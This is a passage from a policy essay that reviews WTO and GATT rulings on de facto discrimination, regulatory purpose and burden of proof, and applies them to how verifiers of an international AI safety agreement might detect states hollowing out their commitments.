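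Chile pointed out that 63 percent of the spirits in the top bracket, and 70 percent of all spirits above 35 degrees, were Chilean. An invented market of 1,000 bottles, which roughly fits the figures from both sides, shows how the tax could protect Chilean distillers even though they were the main ones paying the higher rates.

| | Up to 35° (27%) | Between 35° and 39° (31% to 43%) | Above 39° (47%) | Total |
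|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean bottles | 675 | 63 | 162 | 900 |
| Imported bottles | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 |

Chile's top tax rate applied to 95 percent of imports but only 18 percent of Chilean production. Chile correctly pointed out that most of the bottles taxed at that rate, 162 out of 257, were its own. But Chilean bottles outnumbered imported ones in nearly every bracket because there were so many more of them overall. The Appellate Body held that the test was how all the imports were taxed compared with all the competing domestic spirits, so the mix within one bracket was not decisive.

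The Appellate Body rejected two of the panel's five reasons. The panel had relied on a Chilean regulation that set minimum strengths for whisky, gin and other drinks, so that a foreign distiller could not dilute whisky to 35 degrees and still sell it as whisky. The Appellate Body considered this an ordinary quality standard, common in many markets. The panel had also noted that the new tax followed naturally from earlier taxes that discriminated openly. Chile described this reasoning as "once a thief always a thief", and the Appellate Body agreed with Chile because the reasoning came close to presuming bad faith.

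The old rates were in any case an ambiguous guide, because the reform would cut whisky's disadvantage against ordinary pisco from 45 percentage points to 20 but widen the gap for gin, rum and vodka at 40 degrees from 5 points to 20.

Chile lost on the remaining three reasons: where the brackets began and ended, how far apart the rates were, and how poorly the scale matched its stated aims. The ruling came almost a year before the new rates were due to take effect. A verifier of an AI agreement could likewise examine a suspect law as soon as a government publishes it, instead of waiting a year while models go untested. The rule against using a state's past is harder to recommend. Parties to an AI agreement might reasonably want to count that past against the state, since a mistake could do them more harm than losing a market for spirits.

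### A Philippine tax on raw materials

The Philippines taxed spirits according to their raw materials. The WTO's *Philippines* (2011), an Appellate Body report that WTO members adopted in January 2012, sets out the rates. The tax was 14.68 pesos per proof litre, a measure of alcohol content, on spirits made from sugar cane, coconut, cassava and a few other listed plants. On all other spirits it was 158.73, 317.44 or 634.90 pesos, depending on the retail price. All the listed plants grow in the Philippines, and Filipino distillers used sugar cane for everything, including whisky and brandy. Foreign distillers make whisky from grain, brandy from grapes and tequila from agave. The Philippines therefore taxed all domestic spirits at the low rate and the vast majority of imports at 10 to 40 times that rate.

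Imported rum, which also comes from sugar cane, could still qualify for the low rate if the cane was grown commercially in the country that processed it. But the panel found the tax discriminatory, as the panel in Chile's case had, even though a few weak imported liqueurs qualified for the low rate there.

Most of the argument was about whether the drinks were alike. The Philippines said that whisky made from sugar cane was physically different from whisky made from grain, and submitted chemical analyses. The analyses showed differences, but these were usually larger between two spirits made from the same raw material than between spirits made from different ones. Philippine distillers had also weakened the argument by stripping the natural flavours out of their cane alcohol, adding others to make it taste like whisky or brandy, and selling it under labels that imitated the foreign brands.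 The Appellate Body concluded that products made from different raw materials can still be alike if the difference leaves the competition between them fundamentally unchanged.

The evidence on prices was more mixed. A study submitted by the Philippines estimated the cross-price elasticity between local and imported spirits, which measures how much the price of one affects sales of the other. The estimates ranged from -0.01 to 0.07. At the upper end, a 10 percent rise in the price of one would raise sales of the other by only 0.7 percent, which the study described as low. The panel still found significant competition, and the Appellate Body upheld that finding, although it thought the panel could have explained itself better. The Appellate Body reasoned that such an unequal tax might have created or entrenched the habit of buying local spirits. The same study estimated that the market share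 of imports would grow by 13 to 24.5 percent if the tax were neutral.

The Philippines also argued that the tax could not protect anyone, because most households were too poor to buy imported spirits at any tax rate. The Appellate Body answered that this was an argument about whether the drinks competed, which the panel had already settled. The use of imported alcohol in about half of domestic production did not help the Philippines' case either, because raw alcohol was an ingredient, not one of the competing drinks.

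Governments have long used rules about raw materials to favour some countries' products without naming the countries. *Group Comparison Versus Best Treatment in International Economic Law Non-Discrimination Analysis* (Davies, 2016) describes a Mississippi tax that favoured wine made from a grape native only to the south-eastern United States and the Mediterranean. In 1992 a trade panel held that favouring this grape implied a geographical distinction.

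### Comparing whole groups or single products

In the Chile and Philippines cases, the imbalance was so large that the method of measurement hardly mattered. When a law burdens similar proportions of imports and domestic goods, the outcome depends on which comparison the panel makes.

Ehring (2001), then a lawyer in the Appellate Body's secretariat, distinguished two tests in *De Facto Discrimination in WTO Law*. Under the asymmetry test, a law discriminates if the share of imports that bear the heavier burden is appreciably larger than the share of like domestic products that bear it. The diagonal test compares the worst-treated import with the best-treated like domestic product, so a law discriminates if even one import bears the heavier burden and one like domestic product escapes it.

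Both tests can use the Chilean tax and the 900 Chilean bottles from the invented market. Only the imports change in the table below, as they might if foreign distillers made weaker drinks. A bottle counts as burdened if it is taxed at more than 27 percent.

| Burdened imports | Burdened Chilean bottles | Asymmetry test | Diagonal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 (95%) | 225 of 900 (25%) | Discrimination | Discrimination |
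| 25 of 100 (25%) | 225 of 900 (25%) | No discrimination | Discrimination |
| 5 of 100 (5%) | 225 of 900 (25%) | No discrimination | Discrimination |

In the last row, the tax overall falls much more lightly on imports than on Chilean bottles. It still fails the diagonal test, because five imported bottles are each taxed more heavily than 675 Chilean ones.

Ehring's main objection to the diagonal test was that, once a panel has decided that two products are alike, the test makes it illegal to treat them differently for almost any reason, as long as someone imports the disfavoured one and someone at home makes the favoured one. A ban on asbestos or a rule about recycled glass could fail even if it burdened foreign producers less than domestic ones. The asymmetry test leaves legislators more freedom, and a panel using it doesn't need to investigate their intent when the burden is evenly spread.

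Where there are several rates, Ehring suggested comparing the average tax on each group. In the first row of the table, imports are taxed at 46 percent on average and Chilean bottles at about 31 percent. This method captures both the size of the difference and its spread, but it is hard to apply to regulations, which have no rate.

He acknowledged weaknesses in the asymmetry test. No clear line separates an obvious imbalance, such as 90 percent of imports against 30 percent of domestic goods, from a harmless one, such as 59 percent against 55 percent. The same tax could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another because their industries make different things. The two sides may produce rival statistics, and poorer countries may struggle to pay for theirs. It is also unclear whether a panel should count imports from all countries or only from the complaining country.

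The timing of the count also matters, because domestic producers adapt to their own country's laws faster than foreigners do. When France banned asbestos, French production stopped, and only foreigners had any asbestos left to sell. A count taken after the ban would make it look like discrimination against imports, and the more effective the ban, the worse it would look. Ehring considered measuring the market when a law is introduced, but noted that the duty not to discriminate is continuous and that circumstances change. He still thought it wrong to rely on effects that the law itself had produced.

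A verifier looking for hollowing out would have to do the opposite of this advice. In the invented case, a verifier who did the count on the day the consumer protection act passed would find nothing wrong, because the laboratories were still selling to the public. Their later move to business contracts is the effect the verifier is looking for.

Trade tribunals have not always applied the two tests consistently. In 1989 a panel refused to let the United States offset worse treatment of some imports with better treatment of others, which sounds like the diagonal test. Davies explains the refusal by the practical difficulty of adding up such gains and losses. In the asbestos case of 2001 the Appellate Body said that a complaining state must show that the "group" of like imports is treated worse than the "group" of like domestic products. Later rulings have often repeated the remark, although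 it did not affect the result because Canada had failed to show that asbestos and its substitutes were like products. By 2016 Davies regarded the group comparison as reasonably well established in trade law.

The diagonal approach has had more support in investment arbitration, where a company rather than a state brings the claim and demands treatment as good as any domestic competitor gets. Canada called this reading "absurd and untenable" when defending one such claim. Davies doesn't favour it as a general rule either, because it makes a tribunal ignore relevant evidence. But he accepts that where one foreign and one domestic firm hold most of a market, a tribunal should concentrate on those two.

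Advanced AI resembles that situation more than the spirits trade. In a country with five leading laboratories, exempting one more raises the exempt share by 20 percentage points, so a verifier would learn very little from a percentage. Comparing the laboratories one by one, with some allowance for how much each matters, would probably be more useful.

### Cigarettes and a uniform bond

A heavier burden on imports is not always discrimination. In *Dominican Republic* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body considered a law that required every importer and domestic producer of cigarettes to post a bond of five million pesos as security for taxes. Honduras complained that this uniform sum burdened its cigarettes more than domestic ones.

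The bond did cost the importer of Honduran cigarettes more per cigarette, because it sold fewer than the two large domestic producers. If maintaining the bond costs each company 100,000 pesos a year, a company that sells 100 million cigarettes pays a tenth of a centavo per cigarette, and one that sells 10 million pays a full centavo.

Honduras lost this part of the case before the panel and again on appeal. The Appellate Body attributed the difference in cost to the importer's smaller market share, not to the foreign origin of its cigarettes. A Dominican company of the same size would have had the same cost per cigarette. Patterson, in *WTO Appellate Body Rules on Dominican Republic Cigarette Imports*, welcomed the ruling for making clear that a measure must not give domestic products a competitive advantage over like imports, and that the bond gave them none. The panel did rule against the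 Dominican Republic's tax stamp requirement, import surcharge, foreign exchange fee and consumption tax, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Honduras v. Dominican Republic*.

The reasoning on the bond is sensible but gives a little too little weight to why foreign companies are often small in a market, which is that they arrived late or the government kept them out for years. In the Chilean case, the Appellate Body had recognised that past protection can explain a low volume of imports, and had refused to let a state benefit from it. A fixed cost that only large, established companies can bear easily may therefore protect domestic producers, even though the burden formally depends on size. The Appellate Body later discouraged a broad reading of the ruling, saying in a 2012 case about clove cigarettes that the Dominican decision did not require panels to inquire separately into whether a burden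 is unrelated to foreign origin.

AI rules could easily raise the same question, because safety audits and secure facilities have high fixed costs. If a state charged every laboratory the same large licence fee, and the foreign laboratories in its market were all small, a verifier would first check whether small domestic laboratories paid it too. If they did, the verifier would then ask why the market had no large foreign laboratories.

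## Does it matter what the government intended?

A ministry that charges every laboratory the same large licence fee may want to keep foreign laboratories out, or it may have set the fee to cover its inspections. In the early 1990s, trade panels thought this difference mattered. Under the aims-and-effects test, a regulatory distinction, such as a tax that starts at a certain price, breaks the national treatment rule only if it has both a protectionist aim and a protectionist effect. A WTO panel rejected the test in 1996. Purpose became an issue again in 2012 under a different agreement, and some lawyers think it had never stopped being one.

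### Beer and cars

The test began in a trade dispute over beer and wine. Canada complained about dozens of American federal and state rules, and won on most of them in *United States – Measures Affecting Alcoholic and Malt Beverages*, a report that the GATT's members adopted in 1992. The rules that survived included laws in Colorado, Kansas, Utah and several other states that restricted where shops could sell beer above 3.2 percent alcohol by weight, or regulated how brewers labeled it.

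Canada called the line between strong and weak beer arbitrary, and the panel agreed that beers on either side of it were physically similar. It still held that they need not count as like products, because nothing suggested that the states had drawn the line to protect American brewers. Canadian and American companies both made strong and weak beer, so the rules burdened both. The laws went back to the Temperance movement and the end of Prohibition. Legislators might have cared about public health or tax revenue, and the panel saw no need to decide which, since neither aim involved favouring local brewers. It worried that calling the two beers "like" would make any difference in treatment unlawful, including differences made for environmental reasons.

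The same panel rejected tax credits for small breweries. The United States said the credits were meant to help small producers, and the parties disagreed about whether Minnesota also offered its credit to small foreign breweries. The panel found that beer from a large brewery and beer from a small one are like products. A large Canadian brewer would therefore pay more tax than a small American one on a like product, and the panel ruled against Minnesota without asking what the state had intended. It is hard to see why an innocent aim justified the alcohol limits but not the tax credits.

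Two years later, another panel set out the full test in a dispute over American rules on cars. According to the WTO's *United States – Taxes on Automobiles*, a measure has a protectionist aim if the circumstances of its adoption show that an advantage for domestic products was a desired outcome, not merely an incidental one. The panel thought the best evidence would be the other instruments the government could have used to reach its declared goal. A measure has a protectionist effect if it gives domestic products better competitive opportunities than imports.

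The European Communities had complained first about a luxury tax of 10 percent on the part of a car's price above $30,000. They quoted legislators who seemed to have foreign cars in mind, but the panel refused to rely on such statements alone. The sales figures were also inconclusive. By the European count, American cars made up about 85 percent of sales just below $30,000 and 40 percent just above it. By the American count, they made up 42 percent just below and 90 percent just above.

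The panel cleared the tax, giving more weight to how it worked. The tax on a $33,000 car was only $300, so there was no sudden jump like the one in Chile's tax on spirits. European manufacturers also made plenty of cheaper cars that they could have exported. A government trying to raise money from luxuries would be expected to set the threshold high enough to catch only a few cars.

It also cleared a "gas guzzler" tax of $1,000 to $7,700 on cars that got less than 22.5 miles per gallon. The European side objected that most of the taxed cars were European and that the law left out minivans and other light trucks. Snelson's *Can GATT Article III Recover from Its Head On Collision* traces both taxes to Congress's wish to soften recessions and reduce dependence on foreign oil, and adds that the American car industry's troubles were an important factor in both problems. A legislator who worried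 about oil in 1978 was probably also worried about the car industry, so whether Congress "aimed" at protection depends a good deal on which worry we count as its aim.

The third measure required each manufacturer's cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon, with domestic and foreign cars counted as separate fleets. The European side told the panel that the United Auto Workers, a trade union, had asked for the separation so that American companies could not meet the standard by importing small cars. This was the best evidence of a protectionist aim in the case, but the panel didn't need it, because the rule failed for sorting cars by origin in its own text. The rule was meant to keep work in American factories, yet some of that work moved abroad because of it. Ford cut the American content of its large, inefficient Crown Victoria to below 75 percent so that the car would count as foreign and be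 averaged with Ford's small imports.

Under the GATT a report took effect only if every member agreed, and the members never adopted this one.

### The rejection of the test in 1996

Japan and the United States, one of the complainants, both urged the panel that heard the complaint about Japan's liquor tax to apply the aims-and-effects test. Japan used the test to argue that the tax protected nobody, and the United States used it to argue the opposite. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the panel's reasons for rejecting the test.

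The panel started with the wording. The test comes from the phrase "so as to afford protection", which appears in the opening paragraph of Article III but not in the rule on taxing like products. That is a good argument against applying the test to that rule, but a weaker one for the wider rule on products that merely compete, because the wider rule refers back to the opening paragraph.

The panel's next objection was that the test would make Article XX of the GATT largely redundant. Article XX lists ten exceptions for such purposes as public morals, health and the conservation of natural resources, and a state that relies on the health exception has to show that its measure is necessary. If the state could defeat the complaint earlier by pointing to a health aim, it would never have to show this. The United States had tried to answer this objection by confining the test to laws that are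 neutral on their face, which would leave Article XX for open discrimination. The panel replied that Article III does not distinguish between the two kinds of law.

The reply is correct but incomplete. The list of exceptions dates from 1947, is closed, and omits some ordinary reasons for legislating, such as taxing the rich. If cheap and expensive cars are "like products", and imports bear most of a luxury tax, the government that passed the tax would struggle to find an exception that fits.

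The panel also doubted that anyone could prove a measure's aim, which is sometimes hidden, unlike its effect, which is in principle visible. Legislatures usually have several aims, and somebody would have to decide which one counts. A foreign government may be unable to obtain the full legislative history, and if it does, it will have no rule for ranking the statute, committee reports, speeches by individual members and testimony from interested companies.

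On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body wrote that protection is "not an issue of intent". But it also told panels to look at a law's design, which usually depends partly on what its designers wanted. In the Chilean case three years later, the Appellate Body reconciled the two ideas. It said that tribunals should consider the purposes of the legislature as a whole, to the extent that the statute itself expresses them, but not the intentions of individual legislators, which tribunals have no way to determine.

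Juhyo, a vodka discussed in the Japanese case, once made up almost half of Japan's vodka production. In June 1993 its manufacturer, Suntory, began selling it as shochu, which was taxed much less. The only change the tax law required was to stop filtering the drink through white birch charcoal. The European side told the panel that the shop price fell substantially at once. It is hard to find a reason to tax a drink more because it was filtered through birch charcoal, and looking for one does not require knowing what anyone privately intended.

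*Determining a Measure's Purpose*, a post on a trade law blog, interprets the Chilean ruling as a search for intent carried out "objectively, of course". That seems right, and it makes the remaining distinction narrower than it sounds, though the distinction still changes some outcomes. Suppose a minister boasts at a private dinner that the consumer protection act in the invented case will end safety tests, but the laboratories keep selling to the public and the tests continue. Under the Appellate Body's approach, the boast would not count against the government. A government whose carelessly drafted act did stop the tests would lose, even if its motives were good.

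### Menthol, dolphins and beef

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade took effect with the WTO in 1995. It covers compulsory product rules, such as those on labels and ingredients. It has its own national treatment rule but no list of exceptions like Article XX. A tribunal that condemned every technical rule that hurt imports more than domestic products would therefore leave governments without a defence. In 2012 the Appellate Body had to decide how to deal with this problem.

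The case concerned a 2009 United States law that banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove and cherry, to reduce smoking among young people, but spared menthol. Indonesia made most of the clove cigarettes that Americans smoked, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones, which had about a quarter of the market. The first panel, quoted in *The U.S. – Clove Cigarettes Panel Report* (2011), drew the "obvious conclusion" that the law banned the import and left the like domestic product on sale.

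The Appellate Body agreed with the result but supplied a new test. According to ASIL's *The WTO Appellate Body Outlaws Discrimination in U.S. Flavored Cigarette Ban*, the rule allows harm to imports that "stems exclusively from legitimate regulatory distinctions". Such a distinction is a difference in treatment that a genuine policy goal explains and that the state applies even-handedly. A panel has to examine a law's design, operation and application to determine whether it contains one, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Indonesia v. United States* sets out.

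The menthol exemption failed this examination. The ban covered flavours because they attract young smokers by masking the harshness of tobacco, as the passage quoted in *The Cloves AB Report* (2012) explains, and menthol masks it too. The United States said that banning menthol would leave millions of addicted smokers in withdrawal, burden the health system and create a black market. The Appellate Body answered that the addictive ingredient is nicotine, and that menthol smokers could still buy ordinary cigarettes. Because the reason given for the exemption did not explain it, nobody had to prove that Congress wanted to help American tobacco companies.

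The panel rejected Indonesia's other claim, that the ban on clove cigarettes restricted trade more than necessary, according to the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group. *What Does Cloves Cigarettes Mean For Discrimination Under GATT And Investment Treaties?* (2011) explains that the discrimination lay in excluding menthol, not in banning cloves. The same distinction would help with AI laws. A verifier can accept that a testing requirement is sound and still ask why it exempts research institutes.

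However, the United States could have complied either by banning menthol or by allowing cloves again, since either would have ended the unequal treatment. The two countries settled in 2014, and menthol stayed on sale. Either remedy can be acceptable under a trade agreement, but a safety agreement that required only equal treatment would let a state comply by exempting every laboratory in the country.

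The Appellate Body used the same test on two more American laws within three months. The first law set conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe". Mexico's fleet fishes mainly in the eastern tropical Pacific, where tuna swim beneath dolphins and crews catch the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets. Tuna caught this way could not carry the label, but tuna from other oceans could, without any certificate that the crew had not killed dolphins by other methods. The Appellate Body did not dispute that the nets harm dolphins, but it objected that the United States dealt strictly with the danger in one ocean and hardly at all with the dangers elsewhere.

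The United States twice tightened the conditions for other fisheries. In late 2018 the Appellate Body accepted the amended rules because the conditions in each fishery now matched the risk to dolphins there. Most Mexican tuna still could not carry the label. The harm to Mexico was much the same as before, but it was now lawful because the government's explanation fitted its rules.

The second law made shops label meat with its country of origin. Farmers and slaughterhouses therefore had to record where each animal was born, raised and slaughtered, which was cheapest if they handled only American animals. Canada and Mexico complained. The Appellate Body compared the information producers had to record with the information that reached shoppers. A label could list several countries without matching any of them to a stage of the animal's life. A package could carry a mixed-origin label even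 if all the meat in it was American. Meat in restaurant meals and processed foods needed no label, yet producers had to keep full records for it too. The Appellate Body found no rational basis for requiring so much more information than shoppers received, and called the law's distinctions arbitrary.

*Determining a Measure's Purpose* objects that this is a different kind of inquiry. In the Chilean case, the judges looked at how the tax brackets sorted imported and domestic bottles. In the meat case, at least in the passages quoted in the post, they criticised a badly designed law, and many badly designed laws are not protectionist. The objection is fair for trade law, but the meat ruling may be the more useful of the two for an AI agreement, because a measure can hollow out a commitment without favouring any nationality. A reporting law that makes laboratories file thousands of pages but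 passes on almost nothing to the other parties would have the same fault as the meat labels.

### Why the same test does not apply under the GATT

Once the test under the technical agreement allowed for good reasons, lawyers asked why the test under Article III of the GATT should not do the same. *Questions on Impact of Cloves on GATT National Treatment* (2012) pointed out that the Appellate Body had based its leniency on a vague preamble, while Article III at least refers explicitly to protection.

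The Appellate Body answered this question in 2014, in a case about the European Union's ban on the sale of seal products. The Union had adopted the ban in 2009 because many Europeans regard commercial seal hunts as cruel. An exception for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities covered almost all seal products from Greenland but very few from Canada or Norway. Another exception, for small hunts that manage seal numbers, mostly helped producers within the Union. The Union argued that it had not discriminated because these were legitimate regulatory distinctions. The Appellate Body refused to add that test to Article III:4, the part of the national treatment rule that covers regulations. It reasoned that the GATT already balances free trade against the right to regulate in Article XX. A worse effect on imports as a group is therefore enough for a breach of Article III:4, and the state's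 reasons are considered afterwards, under Article XX.

The Union's defence nearly succeeded, since the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. But the opening words of Article XX also forbid a state to apply an excepted measure in an arbitrary or unjustifiable way, and the Union failed this test because of its exception for indigenous hunts. Those hunts can be as painful for the seal as commercial ones, the criteria were loose enough to admit partly commercial hunts, and the Union had done little to help Canadian Inuit qualify. The Appellate Body had asked very similar questions about menthol. *WTO Seal Products Case Doctrinal and Normative Confusion* blames the treaty's drafters, who covered the same ground in several places without explaining how the rules relate.

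Two recent cases about palm oil show how far the two routes have converged. EU countries must use a certain amount of renewable energy in transport, and a 2018 EU law gradually stops them from counting biofuel toward that amount if it is made from crops that drive farming into forests and peatland. A crop is in this class if, among other conditions, more than 10 percent of its recent expansion took place on carbon-rich land. The European Commission put the figure at 45 percent for palm oil and 8 percent for soya, and only palm oil exceeded the limit. Malaysia and Indonesia grow most of the world's palm oil, while European farmers grow rapeseed, another biofuel crop.

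Panels ruled on Malaysia's complaint in 2024 and on Indonesia's in early 2025. They accepted that the Union was trying to limit emissions and that its measure could help, but found against it because of how it had run the scheme. The Union had not reviewed its data on time, and its procedure for certifying low-risk palm oil had serious defects. The panels treated these faults as arbitrary discrimination under the technical agreement and rejected the Union's defence under Article XX for the same reasons.

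The palm oil rulings are probably the most useful in trade law for anyone worried about outdated compute thresholds, because the panels did not need to decide whether the Commission had neglected its data on purpose. The EU's rule was defensible when it was adopted, but it became a breach partly because nobody had checked it against newer evidence. By the same reasoning, a party could challenge an outdated compute threshold without proving that a government had deliberately let it weaken the commitment. Applying the rulings to AI is an inference, and it would be much stronger under an agreement that, like the EU's law, set a date for review.

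### For and against asking about purpose

The American trade scholar Hudec (1998) called his article *GATT/WTO Constraints on National Regulation* a "requiem" for the aims-and-effects test. He thought tribunals using the test had asked the right questions openly. A tribunal that compares only the physical properties of two products learns nothing about whether a government had a good reason to treat them differently. Hudec expected tribunals to keep considering purpose but to say less about it.

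*Long Live "Aim and Effect"!* (2013) claims that almost all adjudicators apply some version of the aim-and-effect test and differ only about where in the analysis it belongs. Much of the record supports this. The 1992 beer panel considered purpose when deciding which products were alike, the Appellate Body did so in the cigarette case when deciding whether imports were treated worse, and in the seal case it left purpose to the exceptions. But the placement matters more than the post suggests. A state defending a luxury tax can give any honest reason under the first two approaches, but under the third its reason must be on a list of exceptions written in 1947.

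Donald Regan, a law professor at the University of Michigan, defended considering a law's purpose on different grounds in *Regulatory Purpose and "Like Products" in Article III:4 of the GATT* (2002). He feared that tribunals that ignore purpose would end up weighing a law's benefits against its costs to foreign trade, a task he thought should be left to elected governments. A tribunal that looks only for protectionism can leave an expensive or foolish law alone if the government passed it honestly. Howse (2012), in *More from Rob Howse on the Clove Cigarettes Case*, defended a middle course in which a panel first has to find a significant difference in effect, and only then asks whether a legitimate distinction accounts for it. Most laws never get past the first step, so this keeps most ordinary legislation out of court.

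Critics reply that a government with good lawyers can disguise its purpose, and a finance ministry that has read the Chilean ruling will certainly avoid a sudden jump in the rate. But to look even-handed under trade law, a tax has to fall on a fair number of domestic producers, who will complain to their own government, and the more of them it covers, the less it protects. AI agreements lack this safeguard, because a government that narrows the definition of "release" spares every laboratory in the country some work, so none of them has a reason to object.

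Another criticism, which seems harder to answer, is that a measure can have a genuine aim and still operate unfairly, as the palm oil panels found. A tribunal that stopped once it was satisfied with the Union's motives would have missed the stale data and the faulty certificates. Those who prefer to examine a state's aims under the exceptions can also point out that Article XX makes the state name its goal and defend the measure against it. Their difficulty is that Article XX has a closed list of permitted goals. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this by writing a longer list, or by leaving the list open and accepting more disputes about what belongs on it.

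### Applying each approach to a safety measure

Suppose the state in the invented case tested twenty models in the year before its consumer protection act and none in the year after.

Under the aims-and-effects test, the verifier would need the fall from twenty to zero and also evidence that the government had wanted it, such as an internal memo, which governments rarely hand over. The 1994 car panel's advice to look at the alternatives is more practical. The drafters could have limited their definition of release to consumer law, which would have given shoppers the same protection and let the tests continue. The omission suggests intent, but drafters often leave things out by mistake, and an accusation of bad faith between two nuclear powers needs stronger evidence.

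If the verifier followed the seal ruling, the fall in tests would establish the breach, and the government would then have to show that an exception covered its act. Consumer protection would probably not be among the exceptions, so the state would lose the case even if it had never thought about the agreement. An innocent government would give up very little, though, if it only had to amend a definition, and it might find the ruling easier to accept because nobody had accused it of lying.

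Under the approach from the cigarette case, the verifier would examine the distinction between the public and business customers. Consumer law has a good reason for that distinction, since a household can't negotiate a contract or test a product before buying it. But that reason has nothing to do with whether a model can help someone plan an attack, and a model available to forty thousand business customers is unlikely to be much less dangerous than one available to the public. The government might answer that laboratories know who their business customers are and can cut off anyone who misuses a model. That is a serious argument, and the verifier could check it. If the laboratories had never cut anyone off, or could not identify most of the forty thousand, the argument would fail for the same reason as the one about menthol.

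## Who has to prove what, and with which evidence?

If a government argues that its laboratories can cut off business customers who misuse a model, somebody has to produce the relevant records. The verifier may have no way to get them, and the government may not want to hand them over. The burden of proof determines which side loses if nobody produces them. As *Evidence, Proof, and Fact-Finding in WTO Dispute Settlement* points out, the WTO's treaties give panels only general guidance on establishing facts. Panels and the Appellate Body therefore worked out most of the rules case by case.

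### How the burden moves

In July 1995 the United States restricted imports of wool shirts and blouses from India. It relied on a clause in the textile agreement of the time that let a state protect an industry from a surge of imports. India complained and won, but it appealed anyway because the panel had required it to show that the restriction was unlawful. India thought the United States should have had to show that the restriction was lawful.

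In 1997 the WTO's Appellate Body sided with the panel, writing that no system of courts could work if asserting a claim amounted to proof. The state that asserts a fact has to prove it, whether it is the complainant or the defendant. The complaining state therefore goes first and has to present a prima facie case, meaning evidence strong enough to succeed unless the other side answers it. The burden then moves to the defending state, which loses unless it produces enough evidence to rebut the case. If it does, the panel weighs all the evidence, and the defending state wins if the two sides are evenly balanced.

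This was an old practice. In 1952 a panel rejected Norway's claim that Germany had broken the rules on imported sardines, because Norway had not presented enough evidence. (Norway still won, on a ground that required no breach.)

A defending state that relies on an exception, such as those in Article XX of the GATT, has to prove that the exception applies. India argued that the textile clause was also an exception. The Appellate Body disagreed, because it saw the clause as part of a carefully negotiated balance of rights. India therefore had to prove that the United States had misused the clause, and India had done so.

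The same question could decide a dispute about AI. Suppose an agreement does not apply to work "related to national security", and a government says that its largest laboratory does such work. If the clause is an exception, the government has to prove that the laboratory does this work. If the clause instead defines the agreement's scope, the other party may have to prove that it does not, probably without access to the laboratory. The drafters should settle this by adding a sentence that says who has to prove whether the clause applies.

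In a dispute over Canadian drug patents, each side had something to prove. Canada let makers of generic drugs use a patented invention before the patent expired, either to prepare the data that regulators require or to build up stocks for later sale. When the European Communities complained in the late 1990s, Canada had to prove that these were permissible exceptions to patent rights. It succeeded only for the regulatory data. The European Communities had to prove their separate claim that the rule on regulatory data discriminated against drug companies, and they failed.

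### What the text and the numbers can prove

In the spirits cases, panels relied mostly on a law's structure, the size of the tax gap and the shares of imports and domestic products in each category. Weiss (2020), in *WTO Law and Domestic Regulation*, finds the same kinds of evidence in the case against Mexico's tax on soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar. The panel relied on evidence that the tax fell mostly on imported sweeteners, and treated its size as additional evidence that it protected Mexican sugar. Mexico did not really contest this, but the panel still checked that the United States had made out its case. Mexico relied instead on an exception, but could not prove that it applied.

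Price studies have served as supporting evidence. In a 1999 case about soju, a Korean spirit, the Appellate Body did not want estimates of how buyers respond to prices to become the decisive test of whether drinks compete. The Philippines also lost a case over its tax, even though its estimates of that response were low.

A verifier of an AI agreement would often have less evidence. A definition of "release" has no rate, so the verifier would have no gap to measure and would have to rely on who falls inside the definition and what they do next.

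The European claim against a Canadian patent rule failed for lack of evidence about which industries the rule affected. The rule covered any product that needs a regulator's approval, which could include pesticides, cosmetics, cars and aircraft. The European side said that in practice it affected only drug companies. The WTO panel received no systematic data on which industries had used the rule, and the one lawsuit Canada could cite involved a medical device. The panel asked both sides for a practical reason why the rule would affect only drugs, and neither gave one.

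The European side also noted that everyone in the public debate on the law had talked about drugs. Canada did not deny it. The panel answered that legislators often respond to one problem by passing a broader rule, and that this is not discrimination unless the broader scope is a "sham".

That test is useful for the consumer protection act in the invented case, which covers household appliances as well as AI models. A verifier could ask whether the definition of "release" changed anything for a company that makes toasters. If toaster makers had always sold to the public and no other duty depended on the definition, the act's breadth would be poor evidence of innocence.

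The panel also accepted Canada's formal assurance that the rule was open to every industry, and wrote that its finding would no longer be warranted if the assurance proved wrong. An AI body could do the same for a government that wants the benefit of the doubt. The government would give a formal assurance about how it will apply a definition, and the other parties could then hold it to that assurance.

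### What officials say

WTO panels have given little weight to officials' boasts. Brazil, for example, accused Canada of subsidising sales of Canadian regional jets through cheap loans from a state export agency, whose former president had said that its financing gave Canadian exporters "an edge". The WTO's *Canada* (1999), an Appellate Body report, records Canada's reply that the edge came from the staff's skill in arranging complicated financing. The panel found the remark ambiguous, and the Appellate Body saw nothing unreasonable in that finding.

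Brazil also quoted an official as saying that a related company offered airlines with mediocre credit the interest rates normally given to much better borrowers. This statement was more specific, but Brazil could not identify a single loan on such terms.

Brazil did win against another Canadian programme, which funded the development of new aircraft. No document made exports a condition of the funding, so the panel relied on more than a dozen facts, including the industry's dependence on exports, the sales forecasts that officials had considered, and the programme's preference for projects close to market. None of these would have been enough alone. Officials' descriptions of exports as a goal helped because they matched what the programme was doing.

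### Why real effects count for more, and why they may not be enough

In the 1990s Argentina let representatives of its leather tanners attend customs inspections of cattle hides bound for export. The European Communities called this a hidden restriction on exports. The slaughterhouses that sold hides depended on the tanners as customers, and according to the complaint they did not dare to export while the tanners were watching.

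The text of the Argentine rule did not limit exports. The panel, as quoted by Weiss, said it is "inevitable" that actual trade impact carries greater weight in such de facto cases. A state challenging an export ban can produce the law as evidence, but a state challenging a rule that only lets people stand in a customs shed has to show how exporters reacted. This is compatible with the ruling that the states complaining against Japan did not have to prove lost sales, because in that case the disadvantage was evident from the tax rates themselves.

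Argentina's hide exports were unusually low, and hides cost less there than on the world market. This was some sign of an effect, but the WTO panel wanted proof that the tanners' presence was the cause. Argentina argued instead that exporting hides was not worth the trouble because a hide makes up only about 10 percent of the value of a slaughtered animal. The panel held that circumstantial evidence must lead "clearly and convincingly" to the conclusion and that the complaining state must rule out reasonable alternative explanations.

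To show that the tanners were acting together, the European side submitted a trade magazine article, a newspaper editorial, a statement by the slaughterhouses' association and remarks by a politician who had since become agriculture secretary. The panel called this evidence thin. It accepted that a cartel inside another country is hard to prove, but refused to lower the standard of proof for that reason.

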